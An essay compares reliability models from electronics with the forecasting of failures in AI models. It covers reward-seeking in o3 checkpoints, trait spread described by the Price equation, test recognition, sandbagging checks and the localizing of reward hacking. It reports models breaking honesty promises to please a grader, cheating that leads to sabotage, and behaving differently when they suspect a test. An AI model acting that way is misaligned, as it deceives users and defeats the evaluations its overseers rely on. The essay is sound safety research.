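A model of a failure mechanism might predict failures in untested conditions, which counting past failures cannot do. In electronics, such a model needs a known site of damage, a measurable stress at that site, a law that converts the stress into a time to failure, and measured constants. Researchers have some of these for a few failures of learned systems, but they don't seem to have all four for any failure of a widely used system.

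The failure rate of a model with fixed weights depends on the inputs it gets, since the model doesn't wear out with use as a solder joint does. The slow change happens earlier, during training, so the closest counterparts to a fatigue model describe how an unwanted behavior spreads from one training update to the next.

### Reward-seeking

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and each update makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. Both produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards the right things, so counting failures under those conditions cannot distinguish them.

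Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing a model's beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a behavior and another authority, such as the users, wanted the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were the other way round. If $R_1$ is the rate of the behavior in the first copy and $R_2$ the rate in the second, the measure of reward-seeking is

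$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

An earlier version with only one authority failed because models used documents about one authority to infer what another wanted. The two-sided version passed a sensible check in which the team trained three models to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

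They then tested saved versions (checkpoints) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to break an explicit promise to be honest to complete its task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

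The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by 68 at the late one. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favor of the grader also grew during training, while gaps between other pairs of authorities changed much less.

This is strong evidence about the direction of change in that training run, but it does not provide a formula for predicting the next checkpoint. The percentages also do not apply to normal use. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level, probably because they drew attention to honesty. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of input they tested.

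*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that knowing a developer used reinforcement learning isn't enough to predict reward-seeking.

The best evidence of a site comes from another model, Claude Fable 5. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that this model represented the grader internally. When researchers steered the model's activity against this representation, its behavior changed and its training reward fell.

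### From a direction to a rate

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a quantitative framework for describing the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. They want such measurements to give common ground for testing arguments that are still mostly qualitative. But measuring the pressures in one training run is not enough to determine how common a trait will be in the next model.

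The post *Physics of RL* puts forward the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick that works in one environment gains only when training visits that environment, whereas pleasing the grader can pay everywhere. The hypothesis gives only a direction, but the post's toy model comes closer to a rate law. It asks how varied training must be for reward-seeking to win if the model rarely reasons about reward at the start. The boundary is nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so the required variety $D$ depends on the initial probability $p$ as

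$$D = k\,p^{-a}$$

If $a$ were 0.5, a model that was 100 times less likely to reason about reward at the start would need 10 times as much variety. Black's equation has a power law of the same form for current density. Laboratories have measured Black's exponent on real metal lines, but a developer would have to measure $k$ and $a$ on real training runs before using the toy law.

#### An exact equation that cannot forecast

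Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an exact equation for the spread of traits that the reward doesn't target. Let $s$ be 1 for an output with the trait and 0 for one without it, so that the average of $s$ is the trait's frequency $T$. Let $\omega$ be the factor by which an update changes an output's probability. Then

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

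This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If 20 percent of outputs have the trait and an update makes those outputs 10 percent more likely on average, the covariance is 1.1 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.02, and the trait's frequency rises to 22 percent. The full equation has a second term for traits whose score can change while the output stays the same, such as traits a researcher measures inside the network.

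The researchers tested the equation on a small language model, with half a billion parameters, that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each training question came with a hint from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They trained models with hints that were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, much as a laboratory tests parts at several temperatures. After 100 updates, models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate evaluation. The equation closely matched the measured change.

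A simple calculation gives the likely direction in advance. If a model can't do the arithmetic and has four options, it does better by following the hint than by guessing whenever hints are right more than a quarter of the time. If hints are right half the time, for example, each of the other three answers is right about 17 percent of the time.

The equation itself does not give advance warning, because a researcher needs the updated model to calculate $\omega$. A forecast needs a further assumption. In the simplest case, each update multiplies the odds of the trait by a constant $g$, so that after $n$ updates

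$$\frac{T_n}{1-T_n} = g^{\,n}\,\frac{T_0}{1-T_0}$$

If $g$ is 1.02, a trait that starts at 1 in 1,000 reaches half of all outputs after about 350 updates. One that starts at 1 in a million takes about 700. After the first 350 it has reached only 1 in 1,000, so a developer who tested the model then would have little warning that the trait was going to spread. With $g$ at 1.03, both times would be a third shorter. Geodesic, a research group, reports similar rich-get-richer dynamics in its own toy model and stresses how much the result depends on the model's starting point.

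In a real network, $g$ is unlikely to stay constant, because following hints helps less once the model can do the arithmetic, and an update based on one question also changes the answers to others. A single value of $g$ would therefore apply to only part of training, and someone would have to find out where that part ends.

### A mechanism that predicts wrong answers

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, provide a clear case in which a mechanism found on familiar inputs predicted failures on unfamiliar ones. In one of their five tasks, a language model has to say whether a price lies between two bounds. A correct method compares the price with each bound and answers yes if it passes both comparisons. Their more successful technique has three steps:

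1. On familiar questions, the researchers find the part of the network's activity that carries an intermediate result of this method. They copy it from one question into another and check whether the answer changes as it should.
2. For an unfamiliar question, such as one with a lira sign instead of a dollar sign, they copy the same part of the activity into a sample of familiar questions.
3. If the familiar questions now produce the answer that the model gave to the unfamiliar one, the model is probably still using its usual method, and its answer is probably right. If they don't, the answer is more likely to be wrong.

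The researchers don't need to know the right answer to the new question. They scored each technique by how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones. On unfamiliar inputs, their technique scored 13.84 percent higher on average than earlier ones.

A technique can rank answers equally well whether 1 percent or 50 percent of them are wrong, so the ranking doesn't give a failure rate. The model also has to process each new question before its failure can be predicted, which is closer to putting sensors on a circuit board than to predicting the board's life from its design. The researchers need to know the correct method beforehand, and for more open-ended tasks they had identified only part of it. A model that consistently applied a wrong method would probably pass the check.

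*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) based its predictions on correlation alone. Across a population of trained models, certain attention patterns (which parts of the input a network draws on) predicted which models would apply hierarchical rules to new inputs, even where experiments suggested that the patterns suppressed this behavior. Such a pattern is much like a handbook factor based on data from inside the network, and it has the same weakness, since a correlation found in one population of models may not hold in the next. Huang and colleagues found that features with a causal role gave better predictions on unfamiliar inputs than features chosen without regard to cause.

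The table compares these cases with the requirements for a mechanism model in electronics:

| Requirement | Reward-seeking | Following wrong hints | Losing the usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | A representation of the grader, found in a different model | Not identified | Known where researchers know the method |
| Measurable stress | Conflict between the grader and others, present or absent | How often hints are right in training | Type of unfamiliar input, with no scale |
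| Rate law | Direction only, apart from toy models | Exact, but only after the update | None, only a ranking |
| Constants | None that carry over to normal use | Calculated again for every update | Fitted again for each task |

The hint experiment is the closest to a laboratory test of a part, because the researchers could set the stress to any level, though it is also the least like a product.

### Tests that a model recognizes

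The promise test resembles an accelerated life test, such as running a washing machine more often than its owner would, because it forces a conflict that may be rare in normal use. If the model lies in 1 of 10 such conflicts and a conflict arises in 1 of 10,000 ordinary tasks, it would lie in roughly 1 of 100,000 ordinary tasks. This estimate assumes that the model lies as often in test conflicts as in those that arise in use.

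That assumption is becoming harder to defend. Anthropic said in November 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its behavior in the real world harder to predict. Suppose that a model recognizes a fraction $w$ of tests, and fails at a rate of $p_r$ in those and $p_u$ in the others. The measured rate is

$$p_{\text{test}} = w\,p_r + (1-w)\,p_u$$

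If the model never fails when it recognizes a test, a measured failure rate of 1 in 1,000 implies that its failure rate on unrecognized tests, $p_u$, is 1 in 500 when the share of tests it recognizes, $w$, is 50 percent, but 1 in 50 when $w$ is 95 percent. Analysts can't reliably estimate $w$ by reading what the model writes. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity, which found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

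Even this formula may be too simple. Schoen, a co-author of the o3 study, suggests that models consider which graders are likely in a given kind of situation, rather than strictly dividing situations into graded and ungraded.

Test recognition is similar to a hardware test in which a different mechanism operates at high temperature. In both cases the failures in the test are a poor guide to those in use, and in both cases it helps to make the test more like normal use. However, the comparison fails in three ways:

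- Lowering the temperature of an oven restores a chip's normal mechanism. A model may react to any cue, including the wording of a prompt, so a mild test can be as unrepresentative as a harsh one.
- Independent mechanisms with different activation energies always make an extrapolation from a hot oven too optimistic. Test recognition could bias the result in either direction, since a model might also behave worse in a test because it concludes that nothing is at stake.
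- Developers train and select models partly by their test results, which may favor models that recognize tests. No amount of screening teaches a capacitor to recognize an oven.

When a model recognizes that it is being tested, its result can mean the opposite of what it appears to mean. When researchers told models directly what the grader and the users wanted, one model chose the users' preference because it predicted that graders would reward this. A simple count of choices would have recorded it as loyal to users. Højmark and colleagues put the preferences into training documents partly to avoid this problem.

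Learned systems are in some ways easier to study than hardware, because researchers can run the same model on the same task with and without a cue, whereas a capacitor can be tested to destruction only once. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, sketches a check for *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The model gets 20 tasks twice, once with a label announcing a safety evaluation and once without, and a second model scores its answers from 0 to 10. A drop of more than 1.5 points under the label counts as sandbagging. The check measures the effect of announcing a test, and it will underestimate the effect of the model recognizing a test if the model already suspects that the unlabeled tasks are one.

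### Whether there are stable mechanisms to find

Optimists think researchers are starting to find the parts needed for models that predict failures from mechanisms. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarizes an argument by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire that about 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function and only 2 to 4 percent look like arbitrary mixtures. If that holds more widely, researchers may be able to find failure sites in learned systems, though Africa calls the most hopeful version of the argument highly speculative.

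Theories of training have also made some successful predictions. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicted that reinforcement learning should move from simple strategies that perform badly to complex ones that perform well, and confirmed this in a small simulated world. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the most important part of the change in a model's weights follows an almost straight line. Extrapolating the final weights from early training preserved more than 96 percent of the reasoning performance.

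A designer may also be able to create a failure site. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) used a monitor to detect cheating during training, confined what the model learned from the detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, and removed those parameters afterwards. This could prevent even kinds of cheating that the monitor had missed. The experiments used small models and simple monitors, but the idea is attractive for the same reason as a fuse, which confines the damage from an overload to a known place.

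Skeptics doubt that learned behavior has a small, stable set of mechanisms. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that researchers lack a clear account of what counts as a circuit in a network, which would make the site of a failure hard even to define. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favor about equally. These motivations may look the same in training but lead to different failures later, so measuring one would not predict the failures caused by the others.

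Repeated training runs can also produce different models. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained one small model 60 times, using the same prompts in the same order, and let it choose its own rewards. All 60 versions differed somewhat. Some claimed to have feelings, and one praised its own drafts as perfect. This is weak evidence about commercial training, where an outside grader leaves less room for such differences. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* is more relevant because it reviews studies of models that learned to cheat in training. In Anthropic's experiments, cheating led to broad misbehavior such as sabotage. A reproduction with open models consistently produced the cheating, but the broader misbehavior was much less clear.

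The skeptics currently have the better case on broad motives such as reward-seeking, and the optimists on narrow tasks where the correct method is known. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) supports interpretability as a way to evaluate models but describes detecting failures of generalization as a significant challenge. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, are trying to address this with experiments covering more than 100 training sequences and 250 unfamiliar environments. Electronics also lacked a small, fixed set of constants, because each new solder needed its own. But a given solder behaves in much the same way from batch to batch, and nobody has shown this for retrained models.

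### A hybrid method

A hybrid would use mechanisms to decide which conditions matter and counts to supply the failure rates. If $q_c$ is the share of tasks in condition $c$ and $f_c$ is the measured failure rate there, the overall rate is

$$p = \sum_c q_c\,f_c$$

Suppose that the o3 study leads a developer to count separately the tasks in which what the grader appears to reward conflicts with what the user wants. The model fails in 20 percent of these tasks and in 0.1 percent of the rest. If conflicts make up 1 percent of tasks, the overall failure rate is 0.3 percent. If they make up 5 percent of a customer's tasks, the developer can predict a rate of 1.1 percent without a new test. The two rates still come from counting failures in tests, so a model that recognizes the tests will distort the rates.

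Internal signals could help with tasks that nobody has time to grade. If a detector like the one from Huang and colleagues flags a fraction $d$ of wrong answers and a fraction $e$ of right ones, and flags a fraction $q$ of all answers in use, then

$$p = \frac{q - e}{d - e}$$

If $d$ is 80 percent and $e$ is 10 percent, a flag on 17 percent of answers would imply that 10 percent are wrong. The estimate is fairly robust when failures are common. If $e$ has drifted to 12 percent in use, a true failure rate of 10 percent appears as 12.6 percent. The same drift makes a true rate of 1 percent appear as 3.8 percent, so the estimate is of little use for rare failures. The developer would have to grade a fresh sample from time to time to check $d$ and $e$.

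Predicting the next version's behavior is harder. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says that evaluations of current models cannot show what the next generation will do, and the company now prioritizes studying how changes in training shape behavior. One could extrapolate a model's weights from early checkpoints and use the result in the Price equation in place of the real update. Neither study tested this combination, and an extrapolation that preserves reasoning scores could still miss a small change in a rare behavior.

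Steinhardt proposes training a model on the results of many experiments on another model, so that it could predict the results of new ones. This treats questions about a model's behavior as Bayesian inference, which users of Telcordia SR-332 also rely on to combine a handbook failure rate with their own data. A forecast based on a mechanism could serve as the starting estimate, and failures counted in the new version would correct it. If the forecast is 1 failure in 1,000 tasks and is given the same weight as observing 2 failures in 2,000 tasks, then 30 failures in the first 10,000 tasks would raise the estimate to 32 in 12,000, or 1 in 375.

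The weight given to the forecast would matter most for rare failures, because there would be few observed failures to correct the forecast. These are also the cases with the least evidence for choosing the weight. Developers could base it on the accuracy of past forecasts if they recorded a forecast for each version before testing it and published the errors.
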